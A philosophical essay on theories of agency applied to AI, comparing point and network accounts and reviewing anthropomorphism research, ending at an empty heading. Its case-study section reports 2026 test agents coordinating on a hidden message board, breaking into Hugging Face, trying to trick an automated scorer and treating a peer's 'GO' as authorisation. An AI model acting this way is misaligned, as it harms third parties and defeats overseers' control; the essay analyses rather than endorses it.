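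In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) argues that a person and a device can together meet Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency. The person and device must continuously affect each other, as someone and her computer do when each step of a calculation depends on the last. A person and her hat don't interact in this way, so they don't qualify. But Tomczyk grants that the human part is responsible for meeting the conditions, so it isn't clear why the agent should be the pair instead of a person using a computer. A programmer who works with a language model is a harder case, because some of the plans may come from the model. One response is that no single candidate is the agent, and that agency belongs to the relations between them.

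Tomczyk also argues that some human groups are agents. Members of a group create norms by talking to one another, and these norms then govern what the members do. John Mingers had objected that a group doesn't produce its members the way a cell produces its components. People come from elsewhere, can leave, and often belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory avoids this objection by treating communications as the components of a group, with each communication leading to others. Mingers replied that Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from people's interactions.

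In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit give a different reason to take groups seriously as agents. A group's decision can differ from what most of its members would decide. This can also happen when three instances of a language model decide whether to release a software update that should be released only if it works and is secure.

| | Does it work? | Is it secure? | Release it? |
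|---|---|---|---|
| First instance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second instance | Yes | No | No |
| Third instance | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on the first two questions and acts on the results, it releases the update, although two of its three members oppose the release. Asking any one instance what it wants wouldn't reveal what the group will do. This doesn't prove that the group is an agent, since a simple formula could combine the votes. List and Pettit are more confident that a group is an agent if it can notice conflicts among its own positions and revise them.

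Mingers's objection is weaker for groups of instances than for groups of people. An instance with the right tools can start others, give each a role and stop them when the work is done. The instances it starts may never belong to any other group. In a sense, such a group produces its members, though it relies on people for the weights and the hardware.

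## Agency as a relation among people and machines

Calling a group of language-model instances an agent still attributes agency to a single thing, the group. In the terms of *Point and Network Notions of Artificial Intelligence Agency*, that is a point account. Danielle Swanepoel's criteria for genuine agents are another example. She requires an agent to deliberate about itself, be aware of itself over time, be critically aware of its surroundings, and be able to violate norms. An investigator would check these criteria by examining one system at a time.

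On a network account, this procedure can't succeed, because people and machines influence each other so much that an observer sees only what they do together. Even a single AI agent is a network that people have stopped noticing. Rabiza explains this with the French sociologist Bruno Latour's idea of a black box, an alliance of parts so stable that people no longer think about what is inside. An "AI agent" may include designers, hardware, algorithms, training data and even users. Rabiza also hypothesizes that people more readily perceive a network as a single thing when it is opaque.

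### Making a difference

Latour was the best-known proponent of actor-network theory, which studies people and objects together without assuming that only the people act. For him, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle quote his complaint that if action is limited to what humans do with intentions, it's hard to see how a hammer, a basket or a door closer could act.

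One of Latour's examples is a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their keys at the desk when they go out. He asks them to, and few do. He puts up a sign, and a few more comply. Then he attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, and most guests hand theirs in because they don't want to carry it around. A description of the hotel that mentions only people and their wishes therefore doesn't fully explain why guests return their keys.

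Without assuming anything about a thing's mind, one can test whether it is an actor in this sense by removing it, or imagining it removed, and seeing whether events go differently. The sociologist Susanne Krasmann likewise says that having agency means making a difference and requires no consciousness, motives or intention. An actor also doesn't have to be independent. For Latour, many other things always help to make an actor act, and the weight on the key would have no effect without the manager's plan and the guest's pocket.

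### Relations before things

The hotel story starts with a manager, a guest and a key as separate things, then connects them. Karen Barad, a physicist who became a philosopher, objects to this starting point. In *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007), Barad claims that relations come before the things they relate. Barad replaces the word "interaction", which suggests that separate things meet, with "intra-action", through which things first become distinct from one another.

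Barad's argument starts from Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum physics. Measuring a particle's position requires an apparatus with parts fixed in place, while measuring its momentum requires a part that can move when the particle hits it. The same part can't be both fixed and free to move, so Bohr concluded that it makes no sense to say a particle has an exact position or momentum apart from the arrangement used to measure it. Barad adds that the arrangement also determines where the measured object ends and the instrument begins, and extends this claim to the world in general. On this view, agency is the continual process by which such boundaries form and change, rather than something anyone has.

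The step from particles to people is the weak one. Bohr had a specific physical reason for denying that a particle has an exact position before anyone measures it, but there is no similar reason to doubt that a programmer existed before she opened a chat window. A milder claim, that relations create roles, is plausible. Nobody is a buyer until someone is selling, and the programmer becomes a "user" only by using something, but a person must already exist to take on either role.

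### Sharing out the work

The German sociologist Werner Rammert divides an action among the separate people and machines involved in it. If an airliner takes tourists to an island, the pilots, the autopilot, the radar and the air traffic controllers each do part of what we call flying them there. *Extended Creativity* (2025) summarises the account Rammert developed with Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. They break a complex activity into smaller operations and ask who or what carries out each one, under which conditions, and with how much autonomy or influence. At the outset, it doesn't matter whether a person or a program carries out an operation.

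Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer distinguish three levels of agency. At the lowest level, something brings about a change. At the middle level, it could have acted otherwise. At the highest level, it acts with an intention that it or others can use to explain what it did. A thermostat is at the lowest level. A chess engine plausibly reaches the middle level because it selects among many moves. An adult driving to work reaches the highest level, at least when she explains the drive by her intention to get to work.

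These levels make the account finer-grained than Latour's, but they also reintroduce point criteria, because an investigator has to study the autopilot itself to establish that it could have acted otherwise. The investigator might do this by changing the effects of the autopilot's actions and seeing whether it adapts.

### A status that others grant

Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024) argue in *The Matrix of AI Agency* that agency is a social status, a licence granted by a society, and not an inherent quality of a system. In their account, only some entities receive this licence or are able to grant it. They would replace the question of what agency is with questions about how people tell agents from non-agents and when they begin to treat an AI system as an agent.

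Whether this is convincing depends on whether agency is more like driving or marriage. A person can drive without a licence, though not legally, but two people are married only if some community regards them as married. If agency is like marriage, then once we know how a community regards a machine, there is no further fact about its agency to discover inside it. If agency is like driving, Anicker and colleagues have described how people attribute agency, but not the capacity to act.

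There are reasons to think that agency is a capacity rather than a status that others grant. Slave-owning societies denied enslaved people most of the standing of agents, and those people still planned, refused and escaped. A defender of the status view can say that enslaved people recognised one another as agents, and that their owners did so too whenever they punished them. That is true, but a fugitive alone in a forest hardly seems to need anyone's recognition to walk north. Granting a status is also an action, so if every agent owed its agency to a grant, somebody would have had to act before there were any agents. People might confer the status on each other, with no first grantor, but they would still need the capacity to confer it.

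Timaite and Castelle develop the status view with ideas from linguistic anthropology. They follow Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman in dividing agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling whether a behaviour occurs, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise and blame, having a right to behave in a certain way, and having a duty to do so. Someone walking down a street usually has all six. Someone behind the wheel of a self-driving car controls very little of what it does, yet others may hold her accountable for a crash, so flexibility and accountability can be separated.

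### What AI researchers left out

Timaite and Castelle used this division to review how AI researchers define agents. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "AI agent" and "language agent", read the most cited publications, and followed citations backwards to find where each definition came from and forwards to see who had taken it up. They selected a few definitions they considered exemplary and recorded whether each one places agency in an individual or distributes it, and which of the six elements it includes.

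Their table covers six definitions from 1993 to 1997, including Russell and Norvig's. Of the three parts of flexibility, all six definitions include control and composition, but only one, by the multi-agent systems researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes anticipation. That makes 13 of the 18 entries for flexibility positive. Only 1 of the 18 entries for accountability is positive, and it is also for Castelfranchi's definition. He thought a system that benefits from another's action may owe it a favour, which is a kind of duty. His is also the only definition that doesn't place agency wholly in an individual.

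The researchers picked this small sample by hand, so it can't show how common such definitions were. Some of the coding is also open to dispute. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings made "social ability" one of their four marks of an agent, and another reader might have given them credit for anticipation. Still, it's hard to deny the general pattern that these engineers were defining something that senses and acts, without asking who would be responsible for it.

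Timaite and Castelle conclude that the definitions are incoherent, but they concede that this follows only if accountability is essential to agency. A cat can stalk a mouse without anyone praising it or giving it duties. Their review better supports the more modest point that an engineer's claim to have built an agent implies nothing about whether anyone should blame it.

The network accounts deal with the three usual marks of an agent in different ways.

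| Account | Autonomy | Decision-making | Intentional action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latour | Dropped, since other things always help an actor to act | Dropped as a condition | Dropped as a condition |
| Barad | Dropped, since nothing is separate enough to be independent | Spread over the whole arrangement | Spread over the whole arrangement |
| Rammert | Spread over the parts in different degrees | Spread over the parts, from the middle level up | Kept for the highest level |
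| Anicker and colleagues, Timaite and Castelle | An attribution | An attribution | An attribution, often tied to giving reasons on demand |

### One intrusion, two descriptions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to the police and announced an attack by "an autonomous AI agent" without knowing who was behind it. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

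METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of who took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and about 700 went on to join the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were instances of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

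The reports disagree somewhat about the motive. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. A month later, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still names looking up solutions as a primary driver, but adds that most of the agents already had the correct answer. They continued because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. The scorer did not check this, so the effort could not have improved their scores.

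**A point description** starts with individual agents and asks what each was doing. This helps with the disagreement about motive, because the agents may have had different motives. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists several reasons that appear in the agents' written reasoning. Learning about the scorer was the most common, but some agents wanted the solution to a particular task, and others wanted access that the whole group could use. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test suggests a way to check an agent's intention. Under this test, an agent intended to learn how the scorer worked if it would have stopped once given a full description of the scorer, and it intended to get the solution if it would have stopped only once it had one.

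All three marks seem to be present to some extent. The agents had a great deal of operational autonomy, since no human directed the attack and their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task. They also made different choices. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and carried on, while another called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical" and declined. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is hard to describe as just pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them.

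The evidence for these motives comes largely from what the agents wrote before they acted, but a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced it. METR's three investigators also had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

**A network description** starts with the arrangement and identifies what made a difference to the outcome. By Latour's test, the list of actors is long. Many ExploitGym tasks turned out to be impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. A published paper about ExploitGym also made a difference, because reading it made the agents worry about the scorer. So did OpenAI's earlier training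 of models to work in teams and its decision not to run its usual monitoring on these evaluations.

The best evidence for this description is an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards. It found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that surround it in ChatGPT. Anyone who attributes the attack to the model's character alone would have to explain why this tendency weakens so much in different surroundings. A defender of point accounts can reply that people also behave differently in a mob than at home, and we still consider the mob's members agents.

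The two accounts differ most over who decided. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. On a point account, the first agent decided to go ahead and was wrong about who could authorise it. On a network account, the decision took both agents and the message board. The network account explains why the hesitation ended, but the point account is needed to explain why the same message would have had no effect on an agent that had already refused to take part.

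On the status view, agency depends on whom people hold accountable. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the liability questions that The Record expected were also about the company. Hardly anyone proposed punishing the agents, so by this standard they weren't agents in the full sense, however much they did.

The message board complicates this verdict. According to METR, the agents developed rules for putting work on hold, vetoing it and marking who owned it. One complained that another had ignored its requests to pause, and a recruiter urged an agent to honour a commitment. These exchanges look like blame, entitlement and duty, the three parts of accountability that Timaite and Castelle found missing from AI researchers' definitions. Timaite and Castelle had argued that language models are agents only for researchers who set up experiments on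 deception, because instructing a model to want something already treats it as accountable. But nobody at OpenAI had set up the message board. The agents may only have been reproducing habits of teamwork from their training, but someone who holds that agency is a status has to explain why a status that machines grant each other doesn't count. Timaite and Castelle expect AI agency to become coherent when humans or the law consistently hold such systems accountable, so they would probably answer that human recognition is what matters.

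### When everything is an actor

Latour's definition counts anything that makes a difference as an actor, so the paper about ExploitGym is as much an actor as the agents that read it. So is a gust of wind that knocks a woman over. The concept of agency was meant to distinguish what something does from what merely happens to it, and Latour's definition doesn't preserve that distinction. It therefore fails as a criterion for agency if such a criterion must exclude clear non-agents.

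Latour can reply that he wasn't offering such a criterion. He wanted to stop sociologists from deciding what matters before they had looked, and a broad definition is useful for that. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) applies his definition for the same purpose to AI agents that interact with one another. It treats harmful outcomes as products of the whole network of people and machines, and holds that human programming or intent alone can't explain them. An investigator who began with the agents' intentions might never have counted how many of the tasks were impossible.

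Latour also distinguishes intermediaries, which pass on what they receive unchanged, from mediators, which transform it. A cable that carries a message is normally an intermediary, and an agent that reads the message and assigns work to others is a mediator. This distinction doesn't restore the contrast between acting and being acted on. The impossible tasks were mediators, because they transformed what the agents did, but no one thinks that the tasks had aims.

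The status view avoids this objection, because no society authorizes a door closer to act on its own behalf. But it may deny agency to creatures that act without anyone's permission.

### Whether responsibility gets lost

In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour answers the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do" by arguing that a person with a gun is a different actor from either one alone, and that responsibility has to be shared between them. Critics are alarmed that spreading responsibility over every person and object involved may leave no one feeling responsible. The sociologist Monica Casper warned in 1994 that attributing agency to non-humans can deflect attention from the people in charge. Timaite and Castelle fear "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability by blaming their AI agents.

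Point accounts can have the same effect, as when Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) warns that calling AI agents teammates confuses chains of accountability, because a machine has nothing at stake in its relations with colleagues. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), on the other hand, argues that recognising AI systems as actors makes it easier to see where people have built decision-making power into them, without implying that the systems are moral agents or legal persons. These positions are compatible, because a description of events can include a program without treating it as a colleague who can answer for what happened.

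The worry about dilution also wrongly assumes that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that each new actor reduces everyone else's share. Suppose the break-in required agents willing to go beyond their task and a company that wasn't watching them. Removing either would have prevented it. Neither contributed half, and finding out about one doesn't make the other less important. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the team would have acted on the alert, since *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

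Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?* (2024), replies more precisely by separating responsibility from accountability. Responsibility is a duty to do part of the work, and many people can share it. Accountability is an obligation to answer for the outcome, even when someone else did the work, and in Striano's view it can't be shared. A person is accountable only if they had control over whether the outcome occurred and knew, or should have known, that it might. Striano argues that no individual meets these conditions when an artificial agent exceeds what people can control and predict, and that humans should respond by taking on more responsibility, for example by designing systems on the assumption that they will fail and by keeping a way to intervene.

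Striano gives the example of the Dutch tax authority, which falsely accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Striano blames a system called SyRI, though the tax authority used a different risk model. Striano uses the case to argue that nobody who worked on such a system is individually guilty, but that they all share responsibility with the public bodies that should have supervised it.

This excuses people too easily in the Hugging Face case. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed. Perhaps no single person knew enough to be accountable by Striano's standard. But the company as a whole had the information, controlled the tests and should have connected what its staff knew. An organisation can be accountable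 even if that accountability can't be divided among its members.

### Keeping the parts distinct

Striano objects to purely systemic accounts of agency because, if agency belongs to the whole network, it can seem that no part does anything in particular. An assembly line forces a worker to keep up with its pace, and a computer game trains a player's hands and posture. In such cases one part of a system shapes another, and a theory that describes only the whole system leaves out which part does the shaping. Striano thinks this leads to fatalism about technology, because people who want to change an outcome need to know which part to change.

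Striano therefore uses Barad's intra-action to describe what the whole system does, and ordinary interaction to describe how its parts affect each other. Feedback connects the two levels, because when each part adjusts to signals from the others, the system begins to regulate itself in a way that no part does alone. On the message board, for instance, some agents reported results, others adjusted their work, and the group shifted from one project to another within hours.

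The three criteria still apply to the individual parts, in altered forms. Autonomy becomes the ability to modify one's own behaviour based on earlier results, which Striano distinguishes from running automatically. Decision-making becomes selection among possible responses, and purposeful behaviour replaces intentional action, so beliefs and desires are no longer necessary. These criteria distinguish the agents from the paper they read, since its contents stayed the same whatever they did with it, but are less effective at excluding other things. Striano uses the thermostat as an example of feedback and wants to grant agency to every artificial entity, so the combined account still distinguishes among the parts, but it makes nearly all the artificial ones agents.

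In a 2016 discussion of autonomous weapons, which Timaite and Castelle summarise, Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber argue that autonomy is an effect of what people say and do, not a capacity inside a weapon. What people say and do includes practices that join humans and machines and practices that distinguish them. A drone counts as autonomous partly because engineers, officers and lawyers have arranged for it to fire without a further order and have described this as the drone's decision. But Suchman and Weber also insist on spelling out how humans and machines differ. In a network account, both can contribute to an attack in different ways.

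Suchman had identified one such difference in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), which argues that people and machines shape each other but that it is people who put the network together. This fits the drone well and gives a reason to hold the people who arranged the network accountable. It fits the July intrusion less well, because the agents rearranged part of the network themselves. They created a channel between systems that OpenAI had meant to isolate, then gave one another roles. Suchman could answer that they did so inside a test that people had designed and could end. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had set up the board.

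## How people come to see agency in machines

The objection that Latour's definition counts a gust of wind as an actor works only because nearly everyone agrees that wind isn't an agent. Most arguments about criteria for agency rely on such intuitions at some point. These intuitions are fairly reliable about wind but less so about machines, because people readily see agency in things that plainly have none. They usually do so in response to a cue such as movement or speech, which a machine can show without having whatever makes people and animals agents.

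### Motion, response and language

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. Two took the shapes for birds, and the rest wrote about people, often describing the large triangle as a bully.

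The shapes in that film react to one another, so it doesn't show which cue matters. Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman (2000) used a single dot that changed speed and direction once. Observers rated the dot as more alive the more sharply it turned and the more it sped up. Nothing visible had pushed it, so it seemed to move on its own.

An object's responsiveness is a separate cue to agency. Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey (1998) showed one-year-olds a furry object, with or without a face, that beeped and flashed. For some infants it did this whenever they babbled or moved, and for others at unrelated times. The object then turned to one side. Infants looked in the same direction if it had a face or had responded to them, but not otherwise.

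Language may be an even stronger cue. According to a post on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog, infants too young to speak often give more weight to the ability to communicate than to physical resemblance to familiar agents when identifying agents. One explanation is that communication only makes sense between agents. Until recently, almost nothing except a person could hold a conversation, so the cue was very reliable.

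Asking questions can make a program seem to have intentions. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that mostly turned its users' statements back into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied 22 people who used a chatbot for a month and found that its persistent questioning made it seem more intentional to them.

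These cues can easily mislead people about which machine has more of the capacities that matter. A language-model agent that spends hours repairing files unwatched does far more on its own than a chat model answering one prompt, but the chat model's fluent, responsive answer gives people more to react to.

### Reactions without belief

People may treat a machine as a social partner while denying that it is one. In experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues in the 1990s, a computer tutored people, who then rated its performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used another computer or paper, although they denied being polite to a machine. Psychologists call this mindless anthropomorphism. In mindful anthropomorphism, the person sincerely believes that the machine has human traits, as when a user believes that her chatbot is fond of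 her.

In 2023, Evelien Heyselaar repeated an earlier study and reported that people no longer treated desktop computers socially. She suggested that people may respond this way only to new technology.

Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, looked for an indirect sign that people see a robot as an agent. Thirty people played a game in which a balloon on a screen inflated towards a pin. They lost up to 60 points if they stopped the balloon, usually fewer the longer they waited, and 80 to 100 if it burst. They played half of the 120 rounds alone. In the other half, a small robot called Cozmo could also stop the balloon, and they lost nothing if it did. After each round they rated, from 1 to 8, how much control they had felt over the number of points lost.

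A second experiment replaced the robot with a faulty air pump that sometimes broke down before the balloon burst, which saved the player's points as Cozmo's intervention had. In a third experiment, people played with Cozmo on one day and with a human partner on another. The table gives average ratings for rounds in which the player stopped the balloon.

| What else might stop the balloon | People analysed | Control when nothing else could | Control when something else could |
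|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 | 6.50 | 6.23 |
| Faulty air pump | 30 | 5.82 | 5.72 |
| Robot or human partner | 26 | 6.58 | 6.28 |

The drop in players' sense of control was statistically significant with the robot but not with the pump. In the third experiment, the robot and the human partner had similar effects. Worse results can't explain the drop with the robot in the first experiment, because players lost slightly fewer points when it was there. Ciardo and colleagues think that people represent what another agent might do, which interferes with planning their own action and makes them feel less in control.

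The evidence is weaker than it looks, because one drop can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. By the paper's estimates, the robot lowered ratings by 0.29 and the pump by 0.09. The difference between these drops is less than twice its standard error, the usual minimum for significance. Ratings were also lower throughout the pump experiment, perhaps because a broken pump made the whole set-up seem unreliable.

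Even if the robot did have an effect that the pump lacked, players may only have been keeping track of something that might move. Ciardo and colleagues infer that players credited Cozmo with intentions, because a human partner had a similar effect. But players can watch for a partner's hand without thinking about her intentions. Players' sense of control also didn't correlate with how humanlike, lively and intelligent they rated Cozmo. With 26 people, the study could have detected only a fairly strong correlation, but the lack of one fits the idea that the reaction is mindless.

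PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes a later study in which people worked with a virtual partner called Bobby. They again rated their control lower than when they worked alone, but they also perceived less time between their action and its outcome, which psychologists usually treat as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Because the two measures suggest opposite changes in people's sense of agency, neither is a simple measure of how much agency they see in a partner.

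What people are told about a robot also affects how they see it. In *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense of joint agency* (2024), Navare, Ciardo and colleagues found that people felt they were acting together with a robot when the experimenters had presented it as an intentional agent.

### Second thoughts

People often correct their first reaction when they have time to think. Deborah Kelemen and colleagues (2013) asked physical scientists to judge explanations such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". The scientists accepted more of the false explanations when they had to answer quickly. Their training helped them overrule the tendency to see purposes in nature but hadn't removed it.

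Surveys record people's more considered judgements. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the minds of a baby, a dog, a robot and other characters. The answers varied along two dimensions, which the researchers called agency (such as planning and self-control) and experience (such as pain and hunger). "Agency" here is narrower than the capacity to act, and the baby scored low on it.

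*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) applied the same two dimensions to AI. Its 975 participants rated 26 entities and on average placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants for agency. According to the abstract on the Sentience Institute's website, participants thought ChatGPT was no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock. Yet they held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

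People seem to judge responsibility by a different rule from the one they use to judge agency. PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* (2023) describes a similar mismatch in a study where people regarded AI driving assistants as tools but still held them partly responsible for what happened on the road. So reflection doesn't necessarily make someone's views consistent, and researchers who ask about blame may get different answers from those who ask about planning.

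Familiarity doesn't reliably correct people's impressions either. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States, and 67% of them attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT. University of Waterloo's *AI conscious most people say yes* reports that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to see it as conscious. Conversation may create this impression, or people who already have it may enjoy using ChatGPT more. The 67% includes people who thought ChatGPT had very little consciousness, so it needn't contradict the comparison with a rock.

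Facal reports that Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at the IVADO symposium, suggested that calling AI systems agents may encourage people to anthropomorphise them. Some experimental evidence supports this. People with little experience of AI assigned more responsibility to a system when a text described it as an agent than when the text described it as an instrument. The wording made no such difference to people with more experience. Knowing something about AI, rather than merely chatting with it, may protect people from the effects of language.

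For a sociologist, people's attributions of agency to machines are worth studying whether or not they are correct. *Common-sense attributions of AI agency* (Anicker and Flaßhoff, 2024) studies them through an experiment with ChatGPT. Such research is evidence about agency itself only if agency is a status that people grant.

### The agential stance

*Point and Network Notions of Artificial Intelligence Agency* proposes that people who see agency in machines adopt an "agential stance". As in Dennett's intentional stance, the observer uses an attribution to predict and explain what something does, but doesn't ascribe beliefs, goals or any other mental states to it. The observer notices that an outcome closely follows something's behaviour and takes the outcome to be its doing. People can adopt this stance deliberately or mindlessly.

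Rabiza connects the stance with Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. An observer thinking fast sees the machine as a single thing that acts, while one thinking slowly works out what part it plays in a network of people and machines. This pairing is doubtful because an engineer who changes a program's surroundings to see whether it adapts is thinking slowly, but about one system.

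Rabiza's main hypothesis is that people see more agency in a system the less interpretable it is. In Rabiza's account, an opaque system encourages fast thinking, while one whose workings are visible leads people to examine its parts and their roles. Rabiza proposes this hypothesis for future research and doesn't test it.

Adam Waytz and colleagues reported in 2010 that people more readily attributed minds to gadgets that were unpredictable. People whose computers malfunctioned more often were also more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own. Unpredictability is different from opacity, however. Few people know how a microwave works, but hardly anyone thinks it has intentions. Opacity probably matters only when there is also a cue that suggests agency, or some puzzling behaviour to explain.

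Yun and colleagues came closer to addressing Rabiza's question by gradually showing their 22 participants the chatbot's system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. The participants had already used the chatbot for a month, so it would be hard to separate the effect of this information from that of familiarity. System prompts are also an unusual kind of inner working because they are in ordinary language, and an instruction such as "show curiosity about the user" could make a chatbot seem like a person following orders.

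The written reasoning of language models poses the same problem for the hypothesis. A model that writes "I should check the file before deleting it" seems to reveal more of its workings than one that silently checks the file, but it also sounds more like an agent. A better test would show the same behaviour to three groups, giving one group no explanation, another a mechanical explanation and the third the model's written reasoning. If the mechanical explanation lowered attributions of agency and the written reasoning raised them, the hypothesis would hold only for some kinds of interpretability.

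### Useful and wrong

Rabiza suggests that attributing agency to a machine can be rational as a means to an end, such as interacting with it smoothly, even if nothing about the machine strongly supports the attribution. Some psychologists make a similar claim about evolution. Suppose that running from a rustle in the grass takes an animal 1 unit of effort, while staying put when there is a predator does harm equal to 100 units. Running is then the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 100, so an alarm could be useful even if it were false almost 99 times in 100. It is hard to show that human tendencies evolved in this way, but the example shows how a habit of seeing agents could be useful even if it is usually wrong.

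Attributing agency to something can also produce accurate predictions when the agency lies elsewhere. A viewer who sees the large triangle as chasing the small one can predict where it will go next because Heider and Simmel moved the shapes to look like a chase. A chatbot user who thinks of Sam as a friendly helper will predict most of Sam's replies, but she may be surprised when Sam agrees just as warmly with somebody who holds the opposite opinion. Even for a follower of Dennett, a few successful predictions in familiar situations are weak evidence that a machine is an agent.

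Some of the intuitions that philosophers use are more exposed to this problem than others. When people judge that Ernie and his duplicate both act, they are responding to a description of how the two men produce their behaviour rather than to a voice or a face. Someone's feeling that a chatbot means what it says is much more likely to be a response to cues of that kind.

People can miss agency for the same reason. A recommender system that selects videos to keep people watching has no face and doesn't talk, so few users would think of it as pursuing a goal. This is one form of the opposite error, anthropocentric bias.

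These mistakes can have legal consequences. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. If a chatbot's fluent reply makes it seem more like the cause of a harm, a court could divide liability differently.

### Doubting people

The philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel, who spoke at the IVADO symposium, worries about how convincing machines will affect relations between people. Facal reports that he drew on P. F. Strawson's distinction between two stances. In the participant stance, we expect explanations and apologies from others and hold them to account. In the objective stance, we treat someone as a thing to manage or ignore. Morin-Martel thinks that as it becomes harder to tell people from AI systems, we may develop "agentic distrust", a tendency to suspect that whoever we are talking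 to isn't a genuine agent, which would lead us to dismiss some humans as well.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's research shows how easily people can mistake a machine for a person. In their 2025 version of the Turing test, each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time and had to say which was the person. When the machine was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a particular persona, judges chose it 73% of the time. But they knew that one of the two was a machine and had to pick, so the result doesn't show that people are suspicious in ordinary conversations.

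Agentic distrust requires someone both to suspect that she is dealing with a program and to think that a program isn't owed an answer. Nass's participants were polite to what they knew was a computer, so mindless anthropomorphism may offer people some protection from this distrust. Heyselaar's result suggests this protection could fade as a technology becomes familiar.

A tenant who writes to her landlord's office about a broken boiler may get a smooth apology without knowing whether a person or a program wrote it. If she wrongly assumes it was a person, she merely thanks a program needlessly, but if she wrongly assumes it was a program, she may send a clerk abuse that she would never have directed at a person. That is a reason to be polite by default. But trust can lose people money, as when a program sends out thousands of pleas for money and recipients take it for a person in trouble.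 Those victims then have good reason to doubt the next plea, even if it comes from a friend.

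## Applying the same criteria to humans and machines

If a clerk and a program answer a tenant's letter in the same words, many people would say that only the clerk acted. They may be right, but they need a better reason than that the clerk is human. Facal reports that Jeff Sebo cautioned at the IVADO symposium against applying stricter standards to AI than to people.

One can set out the argument behind this caution as two premises and a conclusion.

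1. A criterion of agency picks out some feature F, such as choosing by comparing outcomes, and counts a system as an agent if and only if it has F.
2. What a system is made of affects the verdict only by affecting whether the system has F.
3. Therefore, if a person and a machine are alike in F, either both are agents or neither is.

The conclusion does not settle whether any machine is an agent. A philosopher who thinks that neither infants nor language-model agents can act has applied the same criterion to both, though she may be wrong.

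Most of the disagreement is about what belongs in F. Suppose surgeons replace a small damaged part of a woman's brain with an electronic part that passes on the same signals. She still reaches for a glass when she is thirsty, and it would be strange to say that her reaching is no longer an action. So a small electronic part makes no difference by itself. But she still has a body and a metabolism, and the example doesn't show that those are irrelevant.

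Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, recommend describing a cognitive ability by what a system computes and how, regardless of what the system is made of. If an ability required a living brain by definition, no experiment could show that a machine had it. This rule is sensible for testing whether a model knows grammar, but agency may be more like digestion than grammar. An accurate computer simulation of a stomach doesn't digest anything. Barandiaran and colleagues think that self-maintenance is part of what makes behaviour an action, so they can exclude machines that lack it without applying a double standard. Their opponents have to argue that self-maintenance is irrelevant to agency, because applying the same criteria to humans and machines doesn't establish that.

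### How a test can be unfair

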